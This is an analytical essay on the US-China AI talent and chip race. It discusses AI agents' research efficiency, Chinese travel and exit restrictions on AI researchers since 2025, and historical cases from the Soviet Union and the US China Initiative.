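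The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that chips decide which countries lead in AI. It says Huawei will find it virtually impossible to close the gap with Nvidia, and warns that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce on its own until 2028 or 2029. Chinese laboratories could then close in on the leading American models. This view explains why China trails despite its strong researchers, but it is less able to explain why China trails by so little, unless rented and smuggled chips are most of the reason.

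Comments by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, support both those who emphasize researchers and those who emphasize computing power. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, he described his team and its accumulated know-how as the company's real protection against competitors. He also said that its problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Both statements would fit the view that researchers and chips are complements, since a company with plenty of skilled researchers would then be limited by its supply of chips.

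Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks both camps are looking at the wrong stage. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the countries that rose furthest in past industrial revolutions were those that spread a general-purpose technology most widely through their economies, often not those that invented the most. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy, which Ding credits to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across American industries. American colleges had trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could put them to use. In the 1980s Japan captured much of the market for memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, which Ding attributes to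 the United States having many more people who could write software and apply computers throughout the economy.

On this view, a few thousand elite researchers matter much less than the engineering departments of average universities. Ding has also argued that observers overrate China's technological power, because the country is much better at producing innovations than at spreading them.

Ding is asking about long-run economic power, so he could be right even if chips or talent decide who has the best model. The main disagreement is over how long rivals have to catch up. In Ding's cases, they had decades to copy the inventors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to be different, because systems that help build their successors could turn a temporary lead into a durable one. If so, the country with the best model might be far ahead before the slower contest over diffusion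 was settled.

Chips currently seem to limit China's ability to build the most capable model more than a shortage of researchers does. The November restrictions should test this better than any of the arguments so far. If Chinese models fall well behind over the next year while the researchers stay where they are, access to American chips and model outputs was the main reason they had stayed close. If the lag stays at eight or nine months, the researchers account for more of China's success.

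### When chips can do the research

All of this assumes that researchers are people. Whitfill and Wu also consider an AI system that can do everything a human researcher can, in which case the research workforce becomes

L = H + A × C/c,

where *H* is the number of humans, *C* is the compute available for running AI systems, *c* is the compute that one automated researcher needs at first, and *A* measures how much better algorithms have become since then. Chips would now supply the workers as well as the experiments. A country short of chips would then be short of researchers too, however many people it had trained.

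An additional human researcher would also contribute less. In the example with *a* = 0.5 and *K* = 1, suppose automated researchers raise *L* from 1 to 10. An additional person then adds about a thirtieth as much as before if the elasticity is 0.5, about a third as much if it is 1, and about two thirds as much if it is 2. If automation raised *L* that much, talent flight would hardly affect a country's rank.

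*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. A model's time horizon, as METR defines it, is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart had the time horizon doubling every four months, and the new study finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

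Work inside companies also looks harder for AI than benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

Many researchers would say that coding was never the scarce skill, and that the best people stand out by knowing which experiment to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this judgment separately from coding skill. A coding agent wrote and ran all the code, while either a human expert or an AI model decided what to try next and what to conclude from the results. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing time on one H100. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and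 Oxford. The best human attempt on each of the eight tasks was the standard for comparison.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best experts, with a 95 percent range of 1.15 to 4.37. An average AI attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human one. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of compute used, has doubled only about every 15 months.

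The result is striking because many people expected this skill to stay human for longer. But Jaffe and Sherburn gave every participant a well-defined problem and a quick, reliable way to score solutions. When they withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few tasks that could be chance. They also checked 540 of the models' submissions for components that did not already exist in the literature, and found none. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so the reason may be how little anyone can invent in 40 hours, more than a limit of AI.

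### A few people with many agents

The opposite argument is that automation makes the remaining people more valuable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. However fast the automated tasks become, the human ones limit the pace of research.

Suppose a research project takes a person ten weeks, and agents learn to do nine of those weeks' work almost instantly. Someone who used to finish five projects a year can now finish fifty. If that person leaves and nobody can take over, the laboratory loses fifty projects a year instead of five. Differences in judgement also matter more, because someone who chooses the wrong problems can now waste the work of a thousand agents.

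TasteVal did not test the choice of research problems, which is the most plausible candidate for the part of research that humans will keep doing. Skill at choosing problems is also hard to measure. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, in which the task is to predict which proposal in each pair experienced researchers would prefer. Anthropic estimated that human researchers would agree with the test's answers only 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

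People also know things that a rival can't easily get from an AI agent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help its competitors move faster. People who have worked on those systems take some of that information with them when they change jobs.

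Each argument could be right at a different time. While agents do most of the work but people still choose the problems, a small number of people should matter more than before, and the size of the wider workforce should matter less. Once agents also choose problems well, the value of that small group should fall sharply. At the pace METR and TasteVal report, the first period may last only a year or two, too short for a policy that trains more undergraduates to have much effect.

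The change would not reach every country at once. If AI agents' efficiency at choosing experiments doubles every three months, agents eight months behind the best are about a sixth as efficient. A sixth of Opus 5.5's 2.3 is roughly 0.4, well below the human experts' 1. Chinese laboratories that had to rely on Chinese models would still do better to let their best people choose the experiments, while an American laboratory could already give much of that work to agents. The extrapolation is shaky, since the doubling time could be anywhere from 1.7 to 5 months. But it suggests that the country behind in AI will depend on its researchers for longer than the leader will, and so has more reason to fear losing them.

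## Keeping researchers by restricting their exit

A country that is behind in AI, and so depends on its researchers for longer, has a motive to stop them from leaving. The mildest method is to advise them not to travel. A government can also require them to get permission for each trip, and hold their passports to enforce this. An exit ban stops a named person at the border. Forced labour goes furthest, because the state chooses the person's work as well as the country they live in. The Soviet Union used the harsher methods on its scientists for decades, so historians have been able to judge the results.

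### The closed Soviet border

Soviet citizens had no right to leave the country. Even a trip to a conference abroad required an exit visa, and officials looked into a scientist's politics before granting one.

In 1934, Soviet authorities refused to let the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa return to Cambridge, where he had worked for 13 years, after one of his regular visits home. They bought his Cambridge equipment for £30,000 and built him an institute in Moscow. Although he lost more than a year of experiments, the Soviet Union gained a great physicist. At the institute he became one of the discoverers of superfluidity, the ability of very cold liquid helium to flow without friction, and he later won a Nobel Prize.

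The Soviet Union was able to keep Kapitsa only because he had felt safe enough to visit. The chemist Vladimir Ipatieff went abroad in 1930, after the secret police had begun arresting his colleagues, and never returned. In Chicago he developed processes that helped American refiners make high-octane aviation fuel.

In August 1972 the Soviet government began requiring emigrants to repay the cost of their higher education. A graduate of Moscow State University could owe up to 12,200 roubles, at a time when the average wage was about 130 roubles a month. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, told colleagues in March 1973 that 912 graduates had paid 4.4 million roubles the previous year, or about three years of average pay each. By then 21 American Nobel laureates had protested, and Congress was preparing to deny the Soviet Union normal trade terms. Brezhnev had officials stop collecting the tax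 that month, but Congress still passed the trade law in 1974.

Soviet scientists who applied to emigrate usually lost their jobs, whether or not they were allowed to leave. Alexander Lerner, a leading expert in control theory, applied in 1971 and left in 1988. The state kept him in the country for those 17 years but gave up most of his work. In Moscow, scientists in his position started a Sunday seminar in private flats, and some became prominent protesters. Gehlbach's model of exit and voice predicts such organising, because people who cannot leave have more reason to do it.

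### Prison design bureaus and the atomic bomb

Stalin's secret police arrested Andrei Tupolev, the leading Soviet aircraft designer, in 1937, and the rocket engineer Sergei Korolev in 1938. Korolev spent months at a gold mine in the Kolyma camps, where he lost many of his teeth to scurvy. In 1940 he joined Tupolev in a Moscow prison where inmates designed aircraft. Russians called such prisons sharashkas. The inmates ate far better than camp prisoners, had drawing boards and technical books, and could hope for release if their designs succeeded.

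Tupolev's group designed the Tu-2 bomber while imprisoned. Another prisoner, Vladimir Petlyakov, led the design of the Pe-2 dive bomber, and Soviet factories built more than 11,000 of them. So forced labour can produce advanced engineering. But both men had been designing bombers before their arrest, and would presumably have continued if they had stayed free.

The police also shot some of the people they arrested, who therefore never worked in a sharashka. Among them were the director and the chief engineer of Korolev's institute, shot in January 1938. Asif Siddiqi, a historian of the Soviet space programme, describes the purge as a severe blow to Soviet rocketry. It came while Germany was developing the V-2. Korolev's greatest successes, the first intercontinental missile and the first satellite, came in 1957, 13 years after his release.

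The Soviet atomic project relied on fear and privilege. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is the standard history. Stalin put Lavrenty Beria, his longtime secret police chief, in charge. Stalin also told Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director, that the state could let several thousand people live very well, with country houses and cars. Prisoners mined uranium and built the plants, while the physicists lived comfortably in closed towns they needed permission to leave.

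Holloway repeats a story that after the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, Beria based the honours on the punishments planned for failure. The people he would have shot received the highest award, and those he would have imprisoned received the next one down. Holloway says the story may be apocryphal, but thinks it conveys how the participants felt.

Holloway does not conclude that fear produced the Soviet bomb. Most of the physicists believed after Hiroshima that their country needed one, and they had just lived through a war that killed some 27 million Soviet citizens. Spies had supplied the American design, which Holloway estimates saved a year or two, and the pace depended heavily on the scarce supply of uranium. Fear may have affected the choice of design more than how hard people worked. Kurchatov's team first tested a copy of the American bomb because it was sure to work, although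 they had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested in 1951. A team that expects punishment for failure has good reason to copy a rival's design, which rarely puts a country in the lead.

Soviet physicists had some leverage even under Stalin. In 1949 party ideologists were preparing a campaign against modern physics, like the one that had crippled Soviet genetics. Stalin called it off and, in Holloway's account, told Beria: "Leave them in peace. We can always shoot them later."

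The closed Soviet system could match or beat the United States in a few fields that the state put first and funded lavishly. It did badly in computing, where progress depended on a large commercial industry and many users, and in the late 1960s the government decided to copy IBM's machines. Frontier AI resembles both kinds of field. A few laboratories with enormous budgets build the models, much as in the atomic project, but they draw on ideas and software from many thousands of people outside.

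### China's measures since 2025

China has treated AI researchers far less harshly than the Soviet Union treated the scientists it held in sharashkas, or prison laboratories. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) notes that China has for years held the passports of some academics, public employees and executives of state companies. It appears to have begun extending this practice to private AI companies in early 2025, though most of the evidence for the extension comes from anonymous sources.

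The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province were advising AI leaders to avoid the United States. There was no formal ban. According to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, the officials feared that the leaders might reveal China's progress, or that the United States might detain them as bargaining chips.

The same month, The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key research staff to stop them from going abroad without approval. NDTV presented this as part of a government effort to prevent leaks and defections, but The Decoder noted that nobody had confirmed whether the restrictions came from the company or the state, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees they affected.

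The Manus case is better documented. Manus, a start-up with Chinese roots that makes AI agents, had moved to Singapore before Meta acquired it on 29 December 2025 for a reported $2 billion. In March 2026, China's economic planning agency summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesman said he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban Involving Manus* (2026).

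The planning agency announced in April that it had prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered the companies to reverse it, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). Tencent and other earlier investors then bought Manus back for $2 billion, as Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) reported in August. By September the original founders were running it as an independent company again, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

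Keeping Manus's founders in China probably gave regulators much of their leverage, because the company and its buyer were both abroad. The restriction may not have been a talent policy, since China routinely bars people from leaving when it might investigate them, as Fortune (2026) points out. It also had little effect on the ranking of frontier models, because Manus built its product largely on other companies' models. The case probably matters more as a warning, because the two founders lived in Singapore and could not go home after traveling to Beijing for a meeting.

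In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies were making some AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, get approval before going abroad. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) cites anonymous sources who said this applied to people the state considered strategically important. The criteria were unclear. In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now needed approval too, even for short trips. InternetUA adds that officials plan to restrict more people over time. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk notes that the measures are not a blanket ban and that it is unclear whether they cover every restricted person's family.

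### What the published rules allow

China also published two sets of rules in the summer of 2026. The first, on outbound investment, took effect on 1 July. It restricts "dispatching technical personnel across borders", giving technical guidance abroad and arranging training abroad if these would transfer technology that China does not allow companies to export. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* quotes the passage. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, regulators can now also review deals made entirely outside China if they might affect China's national security. A company trying to move to Singapore as Manus did would now face much clearer rules and much tighter restrictions.

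The second set, on exit and entry, took effect on 15 September. Article 4 lets ministries bar a citizen from leaving if the person has broken rules on exporting technology in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security (*Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, translated in Sinocism, 2026). Bans on this ground have no fixed limit (Zhou, *China's new exit and entry regulation*, 2026), while bans on the other two grounds, border offences and crimes abroad that harm national security, last between six months and three years. Officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, except where this might affect national security or a criminal investigation. That exception could cover most AI cases, so a researcher might learn of a ban only at the airport.

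Lawyers disagree about how far Article 4 reaches. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, read it narrowly. They say that officials must find a violation, that a person's job or employer alone is not enough, and that the regulation creates no general system of exit approval. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on export controls, reads it as a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even if nobody has broken an export rule. The wording of Article 4 favours Song and Guan. But a law in force since 2013 already lets ministries bar anyone who may endanger national security from leaving, so the narrow reading offers researchers less protection than it seems to.

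As Song and Guan read it, the new regulation does not authorise the practice Bloomberg described, in which people who have broken no rule need approval before they travel abroad. If Bloomberg's sources are right, officials are relying on the older law or on informal pressure, perhaps through employers. In discussing public officials, Song and Guan note that an employer's approval procedure and its custody of passports are legally separate from a ban that border police enforce. According to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration, which monitors online discussion, has said that the rules target illegal activity and not ordinary travellers. That could be true of the published regulation, but it gives an engineer at DeepSeek little indication of whether she can attend a conference in Vancouver.

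### Restrictions in democracies

Democracies restrict skilled workers too, though the restrictions usually cover only a particular destination, kind of work or employer. The United States went further in the early 1950s, when the State Department refused passports to people with left-wing views, including the chemist Linus Pauling. The Supreme Court did not limit the practice until 1958.

Taiwan comes closest to China's approach today. Under amendments it passed in 2022, people who work on listed "national core key technologies" with substantial government funding need permission to visit mainland China during that work and for three years afterward. Those who go without permission risk a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million (very roughly $65,000 to $330,000). A separate law punishes passing such technology to China with up to 12 years in prison. The list includes manufacturing processes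 for advanced chips, but engineers at companies without substantial government funding can generally travel freely. People covered by the travel rule can still go to California or Tokyo.

A US rule issued in October 2022 restricts work rather than travel. It bars "US persons", including citizens and green-card holders wherever they live, from supporting the production of advanced chips in China without a licence. Within days, the Dutch company ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers there. The rule also affected Chinese-born engineers who had become American citizens and then returned to run Chinese companies, and who now had to choose between their citizenship and their jobs. Gerald Yin founded the Chinese chip-equipment maker AMEC after a long career in Silicon Valley. The company's earlier annual reports listed him as an American citizen, but its report for 2024 listed him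 as a Chinese one. In his case, the rule seems to have tied a valuable engineer more closely to China.

Private contracts restrict far more AI researchers than either government does. A non-compete clause stops an employee from joining a rival for a set period. Business Insider reported in 2025 that some of Google DeepMind's British staff had to wait up to a year, with pay, before moving to a competitor. Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years. California, where most of the leading American companies are based, has refused to enforce them since the nineteenth century, so the United States has the best models and some of the weakest contractual limits on changing jobs.

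The Australian Institute of International Affairs argues that democracies should not copy China's exit controls, but that they could ask for repayment clauses, cooling-off periods or reports on later jobs where the public has paid for someone's training. The Soviet tax of 1972 was also based on repayment, but Soviet emigrants learned what they owed when they were already trying to leave, whereas a researcher would agree to the terms before accepting the money.

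### What a closed door does to the people outside it

Exit controls immediately reduce departures among the people they cover. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and August 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall. The number reaching West Germany fell from around 200,000 in 1961 to around 20,000 in 1962.

Exit restrictions can also drive away people they don't yet cover. The best evidence comes from non-compete agreements. In 1985 Michigan's legislature repealed the state's ban on them, apparently by accident, creating a natural experiment. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found in 2009 that Michigan's inventors then changed employers about 8 percent less often than inventors in comparable states. But in 2015 Marx and Fleming, with Jasjit Singh, reported that inventors had also become more likely to leave Michigan for states that did not enforce the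 agreements, and that the effect was strongest among those whose work was most influential. Leaving Michigan is much easier than leaving China, so the size of the effect won't carry over, but a young Chinese engineer faces a similar choice. The controls apply once people become important, which gives the most ambitious a reason to leave before then. According to InternetUA, Bloomberg's September report raised the possibility that people with global ambitions would decide early in their careers whether to stay or go.

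The larger risk for China may be that exit controls deter researchers already abroad from returning. In the Carnegie sample of conference authors, 1,847 researchers with Chinese first degrees worked in other countries. If they went home at the rate Sheehan and Zhuang measured among researchers in America, 10 percent over six years, about 31 would return each year. If exit controls covered 400 senior people in the same sample, and 2 percent of them would otherwise leave each year, the controls would keep eight people a year. China would lose as many people as it kept if the controls deterred just over a quarter of the returnees.

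The 400 and the 2 percent are invented, and head counts leave out a lot. Keeping a researcher from joining an American company is worth more to China than gaining a returnee of equal skill, because it also denies a rival that researcher's knowledge. The researchers under the controls are also likely to be better placed than the average returnee. But China would keep losing returnees for as long as people remembered the controls, even if the government lifted them. The controls probably help China for a year or two and hurt it after that, though the early benefit could outweigh the later harm if AI soon takes over most of the research.

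Restricting travel also cuts researchers off from foreign work. The best measure of how much this can harm research comes from the First World War. From 1914 scientists on the two sides stopped meeting, and foreign journals arrived late or not at all. After the war the Allies excluded German and Austrian scientists from international bodies and conferences until 1926. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger used pre-war citations to identify the scientists who had relied on foreign research, and found that their output in top journals then fell behind that of other scientists.

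Those scientists also produced less Nobel-nominated work and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. Productivity fell twice as much among scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of papers as among those who had relied on the top 3 percent. The most prolific scientists lost the most in absolute terms, and they are the people whose exit a government is most likely to restrict.

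China's controls should do much less damage than this, because a researcher in Hangzhou can still read any public paper within minutes. But she loses chances to meet foreign researchers in person. When a hurricane forced American political scientists to cancel their annual meeting in 2012, people who would have attended became 16 percent less likely to write papers together, according to Raquel Campos, Fernanda Leon and Ben McQuillin. Meetings may matter more in AI, because companies don't publish much of what they know about training. They also let Chinese and foreign researchers discuss safety. Travel restrictions keep knowledge from entering China as well as from leaving it, and since China is eight months behind, it probably has more to learn from these meetings than to give away. DeepSeek's success with largely home-trained staff suggests that China can manage without them, though it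 may not show that China could take the lead that way.

No data yet show how the controls have affected Chinese AI. The Carnegie figures predate the approval system that Bloomberg reported, and a further rise in China's retention rate would not by itself show that the controls caused it. Damien Ma, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, told a Singapore newspaper in May that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent, but this was his judgement, not a finding of the study.

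Comparing regions might show whether the 2025 advice had an effect. Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang reportedly gave it, and the reports did not mention Shenzhen, where Tencent is based. If researchers in the first three places cut their foreign conference visits and joint papers more than those in Shenzhen, and their employers began hiring fewer returnees, the advice would be a likely cause. The comparison would understate the effect if people in Shenzhen also stayed home because they expected the same treatment, which is more likely since the wider controls of 2026.

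## When states distrust or exclude their researchers

States use exit controls to keep researchers away from a rival. They also worry that some researchers who already work for them may be passing secrets to that rival. Governments cannot observe loyalty, so they judge people by signs such as where they were born, whom they know and what they have said about politics. These signs are poor guides, and a government that relies on them turns away able people who would have served it well.

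Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 4,000 AI researchers born in a rival state, and that one in a thousand would pass on secrets. Excluding all of them would prevent four leaks, but the country would also lose 3,996 loyal researchers. Even if people born elsewhere were half as likely to leak, which would make birthplace a real clue, the policy would still exclude 999 loyal researchers for every leaker. It makes sense only if one leak does more harm than losing those 999. A leaked bomb design might do that much harm, but most AI secrets probably would not, because they go out of date much faster.

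### Ministers and scientists

The best-known model of this problem comes from *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), in which the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin asked why autocrats so often surround themselves with mediocre people. Gehlbach credits them with the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

A ruler chooses a minister, knowing that someone may later plot against the regime. If that happens, the minister must decide whether to stay loyal or join the plot. A minister who joins a strong plotter is rewarded, but one who joins a weak plotter is executed. Competent ministers are dangerous to the ruler because they are better at telling strong plotters from weak ones.

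For example, suppose that one plot in five would succeed, and that ministers join only if success looks more likely than not. A competent minister judges plots correctly 90 percent of the time. When a plot looks strong to this minister, the chance that it really is strong is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69,

so the minister joins. For a mediocre minister, who is right 60 percent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.27. That minister stays loyal even when the plot looks strong, out of uncertainty more than devotion. Egorov and Sonin conclude that dictators give up competence for safety, and that weak and vulnerable dictators are especially likely to do so.

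One of the two described it in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013) as a "toy model", good for a rough idea but often impractical for precise forecasts. It fits scientists only loosely, because a physicist can rarely topple a government and skill at physics doesn't help anyone judge a coup's chances. But a rival state would pay more for a more skilled scientist, whose knowledge could also do more harm there. Zakharov's later model, in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016), is closer to the case of AI because it accounts for what subordinates could get elsewhere.

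A state in a technological race should tolerate more risk of disloyalty than the dictator in the model does, because a dictator can survive for decades with a poor finance minister, but no country will build the best AI with poor researchers. The officials who run security checks may be more cautious, since they can lose their careers for clearing a spy, while nobody is blamed when a loyal scientist takes a job abroad instead.

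### Klaus Fuchs and Linwei Ding

The best argument for suspicion is the case of Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and Communist who fled to Britain in 1933. Britain interned him as an enemy alien in 1940, then let him join its atomic project in 1941, although its security service had a report that he was a Communist. He soon offered his help to Soviet intelligence. From 1944 he worked at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and in 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, which Soviet physicists copied. If Holloway is right that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two, Fuchs probably did more for a rival state's position than any researcher who merely emigrated.

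A ban on German-born scientists would have stopped Fuchs. It would also have excluded Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, and Rudolf Peierls, who had recruited Fuchs in Britain. In 1940 Peierls and another refugee, Otto Frisch, worked out that a bomb would need only a small amount of the rare isotope uranium-235, which persuaded the British government to take the idea seriously. They had time for the problem partly because Britain considered their Birmingham colleagues' radar work too secret for them. The ban would have missed Theodore Hall, a young physicist from New York who also gave the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb while working at Los Alamos. Checking political opinions would have worked better in Fuchs's case, since he had been an active Communist, but many loyal scientists of his generation had been on the left too.

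The nearest equivalent in AI is the much smaller case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google in May 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing files three years later, while a young Chinese company was trying to recruit him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He took thousands of pages, including details of the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. Business Today (2026) reported that he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, in 2023 and also applied to a Chinese government talent programme.

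In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble." Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison, but Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

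Ding's theft is a better argument for monitoring files than for excluding Chinese engineers. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted Google's material into a notes app, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account over about a year. A colleague scanned his badge at the office to make it look as if he was in California while he was in China. Employers can check for both kinds of behaviour without asking where anyone was born. No public evidence shows that the stolen files helped China produce a leading model.

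### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China in 1935 and became one of the country's best rocket scientists. He helped found what became the Jet Propulsion Laboratory at the California Institute of Technology. He did secret work for the armed forces during the Second World War, and in 1945 the army sent him to Germany to question captured rocket engineers, including Wernher von Braun.

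In June 1950 the government withdrew Qian's security clearance because the FBI believed he had belonged to a Communist group in Pasadena in the 1930s. Qian denied it. He could no longer do much of his work, so he decided to go home to China, but officials stopped him because of what he knew and locked him up for about two weeks. They later ordered his deportation as a Communist but did not carry it out, and for the next five years he could not leave Los Angeles County without permission. The government let him go in 1955, during talks in which China freed captured American airmen. Dan Kimball, a former secretary of the navy, called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did." Iris Chang, who wrote the standard biography, *Thread of the Silkworm* (1995), found no convincing evidence that he had been a party member or a spy.

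China could probably have built missiles without Qian, although people often say that the United States gave China its missile programme by driving him out. He certainly mattered, because in 1956 he became the first head of China's missile research academy and taught the basics of rocketry to a staff who mostly had no experience of it. But the first missile China built, launched in November 1960, was a copy of the Soviet R-2. The Soviet Union had supplied sample missiles, drawings and engineers before it withdrew its help that summer. Two of the programme's leading designers, Ren Xinmin and Tu Shou'e, had also studied in America, and they had gone home in the 1940s without pressure from the FBI. China also developed an atomic bomb under other scientists and tested it in 1964.

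Qian's return therefore probably sped up China's missile programme, perhaps by several years, though nobody can say how many. China gained more than the United States lost, because it had hardly anyone else of his standing. The United States had plenty of other rocket scientists and still reached the Moon first.

China's missile programme also lost people to political suspicion at home. In June 1968, during the Cultural Revolution, a mob beat Yao Tongbin to death. He was the programme's leading materials expert and had taken his doctorate in Birmingham. The prime minister, Zhou Enlai, then ordered protection for other important scientists.

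### What the China Initiative did to American science

In November 2018 the US Department of Justice started the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese espionage and technology theft. It charged about two dozen academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Some prosecutions failed, including that of Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT. Thorp (2022), the editor of the *Science* journals, argued in the editorial *The China Initiative must end* that the campaign had turned up very little evidence of trade secrets reaching China. The department ended the campaign in February 2022.

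Also in 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began asking universities about scientists who had not disclosed foreign money. By July 2021 its inquiries had covered at least 214 scientists, and 90 percent of the cases involved China. A few hundred cases can't do much direct harm to a country's science, so most of the harm, if there was any, must have come from how other scientists responded.

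In *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues looked for scientists with Chinese surnames who first published from American institutions and later from institutions elsewhere. Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary of the study, reports 19,955 such departures between 2010 and 2021. The annual number rose from 900 to 2,621, and the share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 percent. Departures increased by 75 percent after the China Initiative began.

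That last figure is a weak measure of the campaign's effect. If it compares 2021 with 2018, then about 1,500 people left in 2018, and departures had already been growing by 6 to 7 percent a year. At that pace about 1,800 would have left in 2021 anyway, which accounts for a little over a quarter of the rise. The China Initiative may have contributed to the other 800 or so departures, but so may the pandemic and better jobs in China. Xie and colleagues had no comparison group to separate these causes.

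They also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had considered leaving. Among those with federal grants, 45 percent now wanted to avoid applying for them, mostly because they feared legal trouble if they made a mistake on a form. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to respond, and those who considered leaving would not necessarily leave. Still, 89 percent said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology. If they were sincere, most of the scientists the campaign frightened shared the government's goal.

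Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) used a better design to measure the effect on research in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*. They compared 35,140 life scientists in the United States who had co-authored papers with collaborators in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had foreign collaborators but none in China. The two groups' output had followed similar trends until the NIH investigations. Afterwards, the scientists with collaborators in China published about 2 percent fewer biomedical papers than the other group's trend implied, and citations to all their work fell by about 10 percent.

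The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was no worse at universities where the press had reported an investigation than at others. This supports the idea that fear caused most of it. Several of the 12 scientists interviewed said they no longer started projects with Chinese partners, and some had relied on those partners for equipment or for help finding good students. Two had lost NIH funding for several years, and one of them had nearly closed their laboratory.

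Citations are an imperfect measure here, though, because other scientists may have cited the affected group less even if its work got no worse. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers in China began citing American work less. Americans with Chinese partners presumably had more readers in China to lose, so part of the 10 percent decline may come from losing those readers.

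Flynn and colleagues also studied people entering and leaving American science. According to Chemistry World's *US–China tensions appear to be damaging countries' science, analysis finds*, an earlier version of their paper found that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme. Those who did come were 4 percent less likely to stay after graduating. Ethnically Chinese researchers already in the country became 8 to 11 percent less productive and left at a 10 percent higher rate. That 10 percent rise is probably closer to the effect of the political climate than the 75 percent rise in the simple count of departures. Flynn and colleagues attribute these patterns to a chilling effect of perceived hostility and do not think formal policy changes alone can explain them.

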